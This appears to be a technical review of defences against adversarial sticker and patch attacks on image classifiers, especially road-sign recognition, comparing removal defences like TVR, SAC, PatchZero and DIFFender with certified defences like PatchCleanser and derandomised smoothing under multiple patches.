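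Digital watermarking, which masks clusters of influential pixels, and local smoothing are patch defences. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, give the formula for local smoothing, which replaces each pixel x with

x × (1 − λ × g(x))

where g(x) measures how sharply the values change around that pixel and λ sets the strength. Inside a plain sticker g(x) is close to zero, so the formula leaves it as it was, which probably explains why local smoothing corrected none of the photographs.

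The same method appears to work well against a textured patch. When Chiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with a 42 by 42 pixel patch in a corner, a network with local smoothing classified 78% of them correctly. Zhao and Stamm used different networks and images, but the contrast between 78% and zero is a good reason not to assume that a defence against patches will work against stickers.

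On these photographs, Zhao and Stamm's best methods clearly beat the older ones, but their weaker versions don't always. Inpainting with one randomly chosen estimated mask had a post-defence accuracy of 0.6130, almost the same as digital watermarking at 0.6111, and a lower defence rate than median filtering.

### How good were the defender's guesses?

The semi-blind results are based on the assumption that re-running the attack reproduces the attacker's mask. In one set of tests, Zhao and Stamm always included the mask for the correct source and target. With that mask alone, inpainting had a defence rate of 0.6778, the same as for the non-blind defender. The non-blind masks were also digital masks produced when the attack was computed. The identical result suggests that the "estimated" mask and the attacker's mask were the same.

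A real defender would have to reproduce the mask independently. The procedure of Eykholt and colleagues leaves the exact layout to the attacker's judgement, so two people following it could place the stickers differently. They could also start from different photographs of the sign, or shape the stickers differently to resemble graffiti. Zhao and Stamm did not measure how much the defence rate would fall if the estimated mask covered only part of each sticker.

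The defender also had fewer possibilities to consider than it would in practice, because each set contained masks only for the six signs that Zhao and Stamm owned, not for every class in the network's list. A random choice of three masks includes the right one half the time when there are six to choose from, but less than a fifth of the time when there are 16. Ranked selection depends less on the length of the list, but adding classes still gives a wrong one more chances to rank above the true one.

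For the blind method, Zhao and Stamm tried four window sizes and up to four coverage levels, and reported the combination with the highest post-defence accuracy. They describe no separate set of signs for making this choice, so the result is probably optimistic. Accuracy depends heavily on coverage. With the same window size, reducing coverage from 62.5% to 50% lowers post-defence accuracy from 0.7043 to 0.6634. Raising it to 75% improves the defence rate to 0.4701, but the network then misclassifies a quarter of the clean signs and post-defence accuracy falls to 0.6101.

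This search requires photographs of attacked signs, so a defender with no information about the attack could not have run it. "Blind" describes how the method places its windows on each image, but the tuning used knowledge of the attack. Choosing the settings on some signs and testing them on others would show how much that knowledge matters.

### Angles, networks and real graffiti

Zhao and Stamm photographed real stickers, which was a strength of their study. *REAP* (2023), a benchmark for patch attacks on road signs, notes that such physical tests take a lot of resources and uses more realistic simulation as a compromise. But Zhao and Stamm photographed the attacked signs only from the front.

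Eykholt and colleagues had shown that their stickers also work from the side and from a moving car. From an angle, the sign looks compressed and its stickers shift in the image, so the defender would have to find the sign and correct the perspective before applying an estimated mask. If slight misalignment already made inpainting less successful in frontal photographs, as Zhao and Stamm believe, this correction would have to be accurate. Random windows don't need to line up with the stickers, so they might suffer less. The 66 clean photographs taken from different angles could have helped to test part of this, but they had no matching photographs with stickers.

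All the results also come from one small network. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, note that researchers had not tested such sticker attacks on several network designs under a common set-up. A larger network might recognise the sign more easily in a partly inpainted image, or it might be more easily misled by inpainting errors.

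Bayzidi and colleagues point out that ordinary people also put stickers on signs as vandalism, but Zhao and Stamm's clean signs had no stickers. Harmless graffiti already hides part of a sign, so a defence that covers more of the sign could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On real roads, this may happen much more often than an attack.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Zhao and Stamm calculated their stickers against the undefended network and then applied the defence. They did not test an adaptive attack, so their defence rates apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

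Chiang and colleagues show how large the difference can be by attacking two defences, digital watermarking and local smoothing, on ImageNet. They first ignored the defence when optimising the attack, then included it. The table gives the share of images the network still classified correctly.

| Defence and patch size | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing, 42 × 42 pixels | 78% | 14% |
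| Local smoothing, 60 × 60 pixels | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, 42 × 42 pixels | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking, 60 × 60 pixels | 45% | 5% |

Against local smoothing, the attackers included the smoothing formula when calculating how to change the patch. Digital watermarking contains a step that gradients cannot pass through, so they applied this step normally when classifying the image but treated it as if it had changed nothing when calculating the gradient. The attack succeeded with this rough approximation, even though the patch could only lie in a corner.

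An attacker could use the same approach against random windows and inpainting. They would not know which windows the program will choose, but they could average over the random masks as well as over angle, distance and light. They would search for stickers that still work, on average, when the program has repainted some of them.

An attacker could also exploit the ranked selection. With three masks, the defender considers only the classes in second, third and fourth place, so an attacker who pushes the true class down to fifth ensures that the right mask is never used. This needs an extra term in the optimisation and might require larger stickers, since the attack would have to suppress the evidence for the true class as well as produce evidence for a wrong one. Nobody appears to have measured how much harder that is on real signs, so the figures of 0.7001 and 0.4102 are best read as upper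 estimates of what these methods achieve against a determined attacker.

### Little sign of later use

Zhao and Stamm published the photographs along with the method and hoped that other researchers would use them. Zhao (2022) included the defence in a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding new threats against digital forensics and computer vision systems*, but no study by another group appears to have reused the method or the photographs. Drexel University's record of Zhao and Stamm's chapter lists five citations in Scopus.

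Later work on attacks with several patches has mostly used other methods. Byrd Victorica and colleagues study such attacks but do not discuss the sticker defence in their review of related methods. Sharma and colleagues also cover regions and fill them in, but they locate the regions from the image itself, without re-running the attack or choosing windows at random.

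## Removing suspicious regions without counting them

Zhao and Stamm's defender re-runs the attack to estimate where the stickers lie, or covers windows at random. Other defences search the image itself, scoring every part for signs of tampering and erasing whatever scores too high. Some then fill in the erased areas before classification. These defences do not use the number of patches, so in principle one pass can remove four patches as easily as one. But they may miss a patch, or erase so much that the classifier no longer recognises the object.

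### Total-variation resurfacing, step by step

Sharma and colleagues based total-variation resurfacing (TVR) on the observation that patches usually contain stronger pixel-to-pixel changes than natural scenes. The program needs only the image, not the classifier's parameters. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows:

1. It divides the image into 64 blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and treats the red, green and blue values separately, since a patch may disturb one colour more than the others.
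2. Within each block, it adds up the differences between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels. The sum is the block's total variation.
3. For each colour, it sorts the 64 scores and finds Q1, which a quarter of them fall below, and Q3, which three quarters fall below. The threshold is Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), a common rule for spotting outliers.
4. It sets every pixel to zero in the blocks that score above the threshold.
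5. A generative network fills the blank blocks to match their surroundings.

Training penalises the generative network for wrong pixel values and for output that a second network can distinguish from a real photograph. With only the first penalty, the fillings would be blurry. In tests with single patches, filling the gaps improved top-three accuracy by 16% over leaving them blank.

Step 4 of the printed TVR pseudocode has the comparison reversed, so an implementation that follows it would erase the blocks below the threshold. The accompanying text gives the correct comparison.

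### What the threshold catches and misses

If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a block of random noise scores about 500, because it contains 1,512 pairs of adjacent pixels that differ by a third on average. The inside of a flat black sticker scores close to zero. A straight edge between black and white that crosses the whole block adds 1 in each of 28 rows, or 28 in total.

In an invented example, an image has nine blocks, which score 3, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 58 and 500 in one colour. A patterned patch fills the block that scores 500. The block that scores 3 lies inside a flat black sticker. The sticker's edge crosses the block that scores 58, which would otherwise have scored 30. Q1 is the third-lowest score, 30, and Q3 is the seventh-lowest, 50, so the threshold is 50 + 1.5 × (50 − 30) = 80. Only the patterned block scores above 80, so the program erases it and leaves the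 flat sticker in place.

The background can change this outcome. On a plain sign, most blocks score low, so the threshold falls and both the sticker's edges and the lettering may exceed it. Sharma and colleagues tested TVR on patterned patches, and its performance against black and white road-sign stickers is unknown.

Several patches can also defeat the rule by raising the threshold. If patterned patches fill three of the nine blocks, the scores might be 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 500, 500 and 500. Q1 is then 35 and Q3 is 500, so the threshold is 1,197.5 and the program erases nothing. TVR doesn't count patches, but it relies on them affecting less than about a quarter of the blocks.

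### From one patch to four

Sharma and colleagues compared TVR with local gradient smoothing and PatchCleanser on 100 ImageNet photographs and six networks. They placed one to four patches, each covering about 5% of the image, at random positions. Local gradient smoothing, the "local smoothing" that failed on Zhao and Stamm's signs, darkens pixels where values change sharply and, like TVR, doesn't count patches. PatchCleanser classifies many copies of the image, each with a different part covered.

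The table gives the average number of correct answers out of 100 over the six networks.

| Defence | No patch | One patch | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 42 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| TVR | 67 | 62 | 50 | 37 | 23 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 67 | 58 | 44 | 25 | 14 |
| PatchCleanser | 67 | 45 | 21 | 7 | 3 |

TVR has the best average at every number of patches. With two patches, it leads local gradient smoothing by only six images in 100, and smoothing did slightly better on two of the six networks. All six networks classified the same 100 photographs, so their results are not independent. TVR's lead is wider with three and four patches.

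The total area grows with the number of patches, so four of them cover about 20% of the image. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low scores with four patches to how much of the scene the patches hide and how hard it is to reconstruct. The threshold may also contribute. A patch of this size is about 50 pixels wide and touches seven or eight blocks on average, so three patches can touch more than 20 of the 64 blocks. Blocks that a patch only partly covers score lower, so the threshold should rise gradually. Running the same test with the patches' exact positions known would have separated the accuracy lost to missed patches from the accuracy lost to hidden objects.

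The equal-area experiment on Imagenette helps to separate the effect of the number of patches from that of their total area. When patches covered 4% of the image, ResNet18 with TVR classified 95.8% of images correctly with one patch and 96.3% with four. At 12%, its accuracy was 87.4% with one patch and 69.3% with four, whereas VGG16's hardly changed (82.4% and 81.2%). Splitting the same area into more patches can therefore lower accuracy with TVR, though not on every network. Four small patches leave more blocks partly covered than one large patch, which may be why some of those blocks stay below the threshold.

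### Doubts about the PatchCleanser figures

PatchCleanser's basic version handles one patch, and another version handles two but needs more computation. Sharma and colleagues mention both but do not state which one they ran. If they ran the basic version, its design explains its failure against two or more patches.

The drop in accuracy from 67% to 45% with one patch is more surprising, because the method was designed for those conditions. *DorPatch* found that PatchCleanser correctly classified 72% to 87% of images, depending on the attack, when a single patch covered 6% of the image. *DorPatch* used networks trained on partly covered images, while Sharma and colleagues used standard ones. The standard networks may have misclassified images once parts were covered, or the masks may have been too small for the patches.

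PatchCleanser's rows for AlexNet and GoogleNet are also identical under attack (53, 30, 8 and 2), although the two models scored very differently without a defence (31, 4, 2 and 0 for AlexNet; 54, 29, 20 and 10 for GoogleNet). One row is probably a copying error. With both rows left out, PatchCleanser averages 41, 17, 6 and 3 and still comes last among the three defences.

### A segmenter that expects one square

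TVR uses a fixed rule to decide what looks suspicious, but a network can instead learn this from examples. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a defence, SAC, for object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object in a picture. Other researchers have since used SAC with classifiers.

SAC's segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks the pixels above 0.5. It is trained first on 55,000 attacked images, then on patches optimised to make it mark the wrong pixels. Because it may still mark only part of a patch, a step called shape completion extends the marked area. This step tries a square of every plausible size at every position, and erases the whole square if it differs from the marked area in at most γ × s² pixels, where s is the square's side length in pixels. Liu and colleagues prove that this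 covers the entire patch if the marked area is at least that close to the patch's true shape.

The proof assumes a single patch, because the program compares each square with all the marked pixels in the image. Suppose the network perfectly marks two patches of 50 by 50 pixels that lie far apart. A square placed exactly over one patch differs from the marked area by the other patch's 2,500 pixels, which is s². It would qualify only if γ were at least 1, but then the program would also erase every square in an image with no marked pixels. With γ below 1, a square qualifies only if it contains more than half of all marked pixels, which is impossible when two equal patches lie far apart.

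A variant for patches of unknown shape also erases the pixels that the network marked directly. It could remove both patches in this example, but without the guarantee. The loss of protection may be modest, judging by tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with one patch of 100 by 100 pixels per image. Liu and colleagues measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Under an adaptive attack, the undefended detector scored 14.4. Adding the segmenter raised the score to 18.7 with only basic training and to 40.5 after the second round of training. Shape completion raised it further to 44.0. Most of the improvement came from the segmenter, which doesn't assume a single patch, but Liu and colleagues did not test it against several.

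They also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches. The detector reported the object that the attacker wanted in 11 photographs (7.97%) without the defence and three (2.17%) with it. The attack rarely worked even without SAC, so the test is weak evidence of how well SAC would work against an effective printed patch.

### PatchZero and the cost of a missed edge

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues) also trains a network to mark patch pixels, but makes no assumption about the patch's shape. It enlarges the marked area by a few pixels, fills it with the average colour of the training images, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier.

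Training has two stages to help the marking network withstand adaptive attacks. In the first stage, the patches target only the classifier. Once the network marks these reliably, the second stage introduces patches that target both the classifier and the marking network, recalculated at every training step. Starting with the second kind of patch would not work well, because an untrained marking network gives the attack almost random directions for improvement.

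The marking step requires a yes-or-no decision at each pixel, which blocks the gradients an attacker needs. Xu and colleagues therefore replace this decision with a smooth curve when calculating how to change the patch. They tested PatchZero on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, and on RESISC-45, a set of aerial photographs, with patches covering 9%. The table shows the share of images classified correctly under the stronger of their two main attacks on the undefended network.

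| Condition | ImageNet | RESISC-45 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 81.6% | 92.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Attack, patch position known exactly | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| PatchZero, attack ignores the defence | 76.8% | 85.0% |
| PatchZero, attack includes the defence | 70.0% | 76.4% |

The results with known positions show how much accuracy is lost just from erasing the patch. The loss is negligible when the patch covers 2% of the image, but almost six percentage points when it covers 9%. Erasing four patches of 5% each would presumably reduce accuracy much more, even if a program found them all.

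The rest of the loss comes from imperfect marking. On the aerial photographs, the network still marked 98.8% of patch pixels under the adaptive attack, compared with 99.8% otherwise. These patches contain about 5,900 pixels each, so the network missed about 70 per patch on average. Xu and colleagues observed that missed pixels, especially along the border, can affect overall accuracy. Several small patches have more border than one large patch of the same total area, so this weakness might grow with the number of patches. Xu and colleagues tested only one patch per image, so their results don't show whether it does.

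PatchZero also failed when a patch had a texture similar to its background or covered the main object. However, it is fast, classifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images in 12 minutes, compared with eight minutes without a defence and 758 with PatchCleanser.

### Locating patches by removing noise

In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. They first tried adding noise to the whole attacked image and letting the model remove it, but a little noise left the patch intact, and enough noise to destroy the patch also destroyed the object. At about half the maximum noise level, they found that the model restored the ordinary parts of the image consistently, while its versions of the patch varied from one attempt to the next.

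DIFFender uses this variation to find the patch. It adds noise to the image, and a model predicts the clean picture twice, once with a text prompt tuned for the task and once with an empty prompt. DIFFender repeats this three times, averages the differences between the two predictions, and marks the areas where the average is large. It then smooths and slightly enlarges the marked area, and the same model repaints it. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts on only eight attacked images.

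They suggest that the model handles patches poorly because their patterns are more complex than those in real photographs, or because even a meaningful sticker looks out of place. If the second explanation holds, the method might find a flat sticker that TVR would miss. The marked area can have any number of pieces, but the published comparison varies the attack type and the classifier, not the number of patches.

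Kang and colleagues tested several defences on 512 ImageNet images that the undefended Inception-v3 network had classified correctly. The table includes four attacks: Brown and colleagues' patch, LaVAN, GDPA and RHDE. GDPA optimises a patch's position along with its pattern, and RHDE searches for the best position for a realistic sticker. For Brown and colleagues' patch and LaVAN, the attacker took the defence into account.

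| Defence | No attack | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 64.8% | 39.8% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 87.9% | 55.5% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 41.0% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

DIFFender did best against all four attacks, but its advantage over the other defences was small against realistic stickers. SAC barely improved on having no defence against these stickers, because its network had learned to recognise optimised patterns, which realistic stickers don't have. For defending road signs, the results for realistic stickers are probably more informative than the impressive figures for patterned patches.

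Repainting the marked area contributed less to accuracy than locating it. When the program blacked out the area instead of repainting it, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.0% against Brown and colleagues' patch, and from 71.9% to 66.8% against LaVAN. Kang and colleagues also put printed stickers on ten kinds of everyday object and filmed the objects from several angles and distances. The network classified 29% to 42% of the frames correctly without the defence and 74% to 81% with it.

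The adaptive attacks in this comparison may have been too weak. Chiang and colleagues had attacked local gradient smoothing and reduced its accuracy to 14%, compared with 50% to 56% here, although they used different networks and possibly larger patches. On Swin-S, a second network that Kang and colleagues tested, DIFFender scored 94.5% under attack and 93.8% on clean images. That difference is within chance, so the attack had no measurable effect.

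### Few recent tests with several patches

Newer removal defences still mostly address one patch. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) assumes an attacker who can put a patch of unknown size anywhere in the image, but it describes the patch as a single restricted region. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to regenerate the whole image, then copies the regenerated content into the regions that look adversarial. This should work the same way for any number of patches, but *DisPatch* is a defence for object detectors, so it is not evidence about classifiers.

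The detector of Byrd Victorica and colleagues recognised whether an image was under attack with at least 96.64% accuracy on classification tasks, with one, two or four patches. It does not repair the image. Their follow-up, *Saliuitl*, adds recovery and appears to be the main recent exception to the focus on single patches. No removal defence for classifiers from 2026 seems to have been tested against several patches.

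### When the attacker also targets the detector

An adaptive attacker has to keep the variation in each block below TVR's threshold to get past the defence. A cluttered background makes this easier because it raises the threshold. Sharma and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier in some tests, but did not optimise the patches against TVR itself, so TVR's reported figures apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

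According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, whenever a defender fixes a threshold, an attacker can produce images that look normal at exactly that setting. Their detector uses many thresholds partly to make this harder.

Judging by the measured losses, training against adaptive attacks also seems to help. The detection scores are mean average precision and the others are accuracy, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

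| Defence and test | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing, object detection on COCO | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC, object detection on COCO | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, basic attack | 75.6% | 55.5% |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, attack with automatic step size | 76.8% | 70.0% |

SAC lost only a single point, but Xu and colleagues argue that the attack on it was weaker than theirs. To get past SAC's yes-or-no marking step, Liu and colleagues treated it as if it passed the probabilities through unchanged. Xu and colleagues think their smooth curve gives the attacker better information, but they could not test this on SAC because its code was not yet available. PatchZero's results show how much the choice of attack matters, since the basic attack did more damage than the supposedly stronger one once it took the defence into account.

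Later evidence supports the suspicion about SAC. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch optimised to be hard to see. It succeeded every time against SAC, while the best of the other attacks tested succeeded in 11.6% of cases. It also got past Jedi, *Jujutsu*, digital watermarking and DIFFender at high rates. In about 70% of the attacked images, the region with the most influence on the network did not overlap the patch. Zhao and Stamm had used two heat maps to make the same point about flat stickers. A faint pattern is likely to be harder to print and photograph than a bold one, so the attack may succeed less often against a camera on the road.

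An attacker may not need to know the defence to defeat it. He et al. split a patch into many separate pieces, made it inconspicuous, and optimised it to survive being partly covered. With 3% of the image under attack, local gradient smoothing kept 35.9% of answers correct and digital watermarking 19.6%, although the attack had not taken either defence into account. Both defences scored above 98% against ordinary single patches of the same total area. Those scores are oddly higher than the same defences' results on clean images (96.0% and 90.9%), so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. The experiment also changed the number of pieces, their visibility and their resistance to covering all at once, so it cannot show which change defeated the defences, though a real attacker could combine all three.

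## Guarantees when the attacker has several patches

Developers can test a removal defence only against attacks that already exist, so a new attack may still defeat it. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no attack within stated limits can change the correct answer, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Most published certificates assume the attacker uses only one patch. Certificates for several patches exist, but they need more computation and cover fewer images.

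### What a certificate covers

To certify a test image, a researcher takes the clean image and its correct label and checks a condition that guarantees a correct answer under every permitted attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against one square patch that covers 2% of the image. The system classifies at least that share of the test images correctly, whatever the attacker prints and wherever the patch lies.

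The proof allows any pixel values inside the patch, so the guarantee is the same for a flat black sticker as for a dense pattern. Local smoothing was useless on road signs because the stickers lacked texture, but a lack of texture does not weaken this guarantee.

The guarantee holds only within set limits on the number, size and shape of the patches. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, a patch covering 1% of the picture is a sticker 7.5 centimetres square. If the attacker uses larger stickers, or more of them, than the proof allows, the defence may still work, but the guarantee no longer applies.

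Certification also needs the correct label, which is unknown for a new photograph. Certified accuracy therefore only estimates how often the defence will hold on similar images, and a driver cannot use it to determine whether the classifier's answer for the sign ahead can be trusted.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier and needs no access to its inner layers. In its standard form, it handles one patch as follows:

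1. The program makes 36 copies of the image and blacks out a different square in each. The squares overlap enough for at least one of them to hide the whole patch, wherever it lies.
2. The classifier labels all 36 copies. If the labels agree, the program outputs that label and stops.
3. If they disagree, the program notes the majority label and examines each copy that received a different one. It adds a second mask to that copy, again trying all 36 positions.
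4. If the 36 doubly masked copies all receive the same label, the program outputs it. If not, it discards that copy and examines the next.
5. If no minority label survives, the program outputs the majority label.

If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, they must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to hide every patch of width p. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with six mask positions in each direction, s is 33, so the masks are 64 pixels wide and each hides about 8% of the image.

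Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 45". After the first round of masking, 34 copies have that label, one has "yield" and one has "stop". The program adds second masks to the "yield" copy. One of these hides the sticker and changes the label to "stop". Because the copy's labels now differ, the program discards it. In the "stop" copy, the first mask already hides the sticker. All 36 second masks leave the label at "stop", so the program outputs "stop".

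### Why the proof works for one patch

The proof depends on a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. The classifier must label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including two masks in the same place.

Now the attacker adds a patch to an image that meets this condition. A mask that hides the patch leaves exactly the picture it would have left on the clean image, so the classifier labels that copy correctly. This rules out each way in which the program could output a wrong label:

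- The 36 copies cannot agree on a wrong label, because at least one of them receives the correct one.
- A wrong minority label cannot survive the second round. One of the second masks hides the patch, and the result is the clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels correctly.
- A wrong majority label cannot win by default. The copy whose mask hides the patch would then be in the minority, and it would pass the second round.

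The argument for PatchCleanser's guarantee fails at its first step if the attacker puts two stickers in opposite corners, because no single mask hides both. The classifier may then give all 36 masked copies the attacker's label, in which case PatchCleanser outputs that label without starting the second round. This may explain its poor results in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

### From one mask to combinations

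To handle K patches, the program replaces each mask with a combination of K masks. At least one combination hides all the patches, and the rest of the proof stays the same. Since the second round adds K more masks, the classifier must label the clean image correctly under every combination of 2K masks.

With 36 mask positions, certifying an image against one patch requires checking 36 single masks and 630 pairs, or 666 distinct masked images. Certifying it against two patches adds 7,140 triples and 58,905 sets of four.

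| Patches | Masked copies in the first round | Masked images needed to certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

Researchers certify test images in advance, so the work counted in the last column can be slow. The middle column matters more in use, because the program has to run the first round on every photograph. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 36 masks on one graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 666 copies would take about 12 seconds. A car at 20 miles per hour travels about 110 metres in that time. Several processors could share the work, since the copies are independent.

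Using nine mask positions instead of 36 sharply reduces the number of masked images needed to certify against two patches, to 255. But the masks have to be larger to leave no gaps. For 1% patches, they would be 90 pixels wide instead of 56, and four of them could hide 65% of the image instead of 25%. Few images would remain recognisable under every combination of four such masks.

### The test with two patches

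Xiang and colleagues tested the extension on 500 random images each from Imagenette, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes). They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into blocks and relates them to each other. When set up to defend against two square patches, each covering 1% of the image, the system classified 98.8% of clean Imagenette images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 89.2%.

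| Attack allowed | Imagenette, clean accuracy | Imagenette, certified | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 99.6% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| One 2% square | 99.2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 98.8% | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |
| One rectangle of up to 1%, any proportions | 99.2% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |

PatchCleanser has provided guarantees against several patches since 2021. On Imagenette, its certified accuracy against two patches is higher than that of the earlier certified defences against a single patch of the same total area.

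Splitting a 2% patch into two 1% patches lowers certified accuracy by 6 percentage points on Imagenette and 17 on ImageNet. Most of this drop probably comes from the masks, which can hide more of the image when there are two patches. With the standard 36 positions, two masks for a 2% patch hide at most 16% of the image, while four masks for two 1% patches can hide 25%. A classifier choosing among Imagenette's ten very different classes can tolerate this better than one distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000. Road signs may fall in between, since there are few classes but two speed-limit signs can differ by a single digit.

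The last row of the table concerns patch shape. Real stickers are often long strips, which a square mask of the same area would not hide. Xiang and colleagues added masks for six rectangles that together can cover any rectangular patch of up to 1% of the image. Defending against two strips would require combinations of these masks, further increasing the number of masked images.

Stickers that lie close together are easier to defend against, because one large mask can hide the whole group and the one-patch certificate then applies. On ImageNet, certified accuracy is 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which is half as wide as the image. The 64-pixel figure is almost the same as the figure for two small patches anywhere in the image.

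### Votes from vertical bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limit how much of the classifier's evidence a patch can affect. Their classifier sees one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest replaced by a special "no data" value. One band starts at each column, wrapping around at the image's edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands. For each band, the classifier votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, or abstains if none does. The final prediction is the class with the most votes across all bands.

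Related methods classify a random sample of reduced images and estimate the vote from it, with some error. This method is called "de-randomised" because it has few enough bands to try them all and count the votes exactly.

A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. In each of them, the attacker may remove a vote for the correct class and add one for a wrong class, which reduces the lead by two. The answer is safe if the correct class leads every other class by at least

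2(m + s − 1)

votes, plus one in some cases to settle ties. Levine and Feizi prove this for one patch, but the same count works for K patches. If the patches are at least s − 1 pixels apart horizontally, they touch separate sets of bands and the required lead is about 2K(m + s − 1). Stickers directly above one another touch the same bands and count as one, but an attacker who knows the defence would avoid that layout.

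In a 224-pixel image with bands 19 pixels wide and patches 32 pixels wide, one patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the correct class needs a lead of 100 votes. Two patches require a lead of 200, and three would require 300, which is impossible with 224 bands.

Part of this increase comes from the larger total area. In the right-hand columns of the table, the total area stays close to that of a single 32-pixel patch, with widths rounded to whole pixels.

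| Patches | Lead needed, each patch 32 pixels wide | Width of each patch at equal total area | Lead needed at equal total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 23 | 164 |
| 3 | 300 (impossible) | 18 | 216 |
| 4 | 400 (impossible) | 16 | 272 (impossible) |

At equal area, certifying against three patches is possible in theory, but only if the vote is almost unanimous. Shrinking the patches helps little because even a single altered pixel touches 19 bands. Six pixels spread across the image touch 114 bands, more than half of the total, so no certificate is possible. Six altered pixels would rarely change a real vote, however, so the proof can fail with far fewer altered pixels than an attack needs.

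Accuracy is low even with one patch. On ImageNet, with a 42-pixel patch, Levine and Feizi report a certified accuracy of 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 44.6%. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that such guarantees depend on assumptions about patch size and placement that can fail, for example in medical images, where artefacts may be spread over several regions.

A certificate can also cover patches in any layout. Levine and Feizi compare their method with an existing defence against sparse attacks, which classifies the image from a random selection of single pixels. Its guarantee covers any arrangement of a given number of altered pixels, and so any number of patches with that total area. But to withstand 1,024 altered pixels in a 224×224 image, the area of one 32×32 patch, more than half of the random selections must miss all of them. This requires each selection to contain at most 33 of the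 image's 50,176 pixels, which is probably too few for any classifier to recognise a photograph.

### Limiting what each window can contribute

Bands work poorly against several patches because there are few bands and each runs the full height of the image. Small square windows, such as those in PatchGuard, are more numerous, and a patch reaches a smaller share of them. Xiang and colleagues found that in successful attacks on an ordinary network, the patch created extremely large scores for the wrong class in some local features. In a simple average, these scores can outweigh all the evidence from features the patch doesn't affect.

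PatchGuard searches for abnormal features and removes them, a step designed for one connected region. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues describe as a special case of their framework, instead limits each window's score to a fixed range, so it doesn't have to find the patch. Its proof requires only an upper bound on how many windows the attacker can reach, whether those windows are together or scattered across the image.

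Suppose windows 17 pixels wide start every eight pixels, giving 26 rows of 26, or 676 in total. Each window gives every class a score between 0 and 1. A 32-pixel patch overlaps at most 6 × 6 = 36 windows. In each, the attacker can lower the correct class's score by at most 1 and raise a wrong one's by at most 1, so a lead of more than 72 points in total score is safe. The lead must exceed 144 points for two such patches and 216 for three. The largest possible lead is 676, so a guarantee is possible against up to nine patches, whereas the bands in the earlier example allow only two.

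The number of patches still matters indirectly, as with the stickers on the square sign. Four 16-pixel patches reach 64 of these windows, while one 32-pixel patch of the same total area reaches 36.

The bigger problem is that real images seldom produce such large leads after the program clips the scores. The table gives the results PatchCleanser reports for one 2% patch, with the time per ImageNet photograph.

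| Defence | Imagenette, clean / certified | ImageNet, clean / certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 99.6% / 96.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchGuard, removing abnormal features | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 44 ms |
| Vertical bands | 92.1% / 79.1% | 44.4% / 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| Clipped BagNet | 94.9% / 60.9% | 49.5% / 7.1% | 12 ms |

Clipped BagNet is by far the fastest but has the lowest certified accuracy. An undefended vision transformer classifies 84.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and switching to Clipped BagNet lowers this clean accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Much of that loss comes from the small windows, and PatchGuard has nearly the same problem. PatchGuard's certified accuracy on Imagenette is 26 points higher than Clipped BagNet's, which gives a rough idea of how much a defence gains by assuming a single patch.

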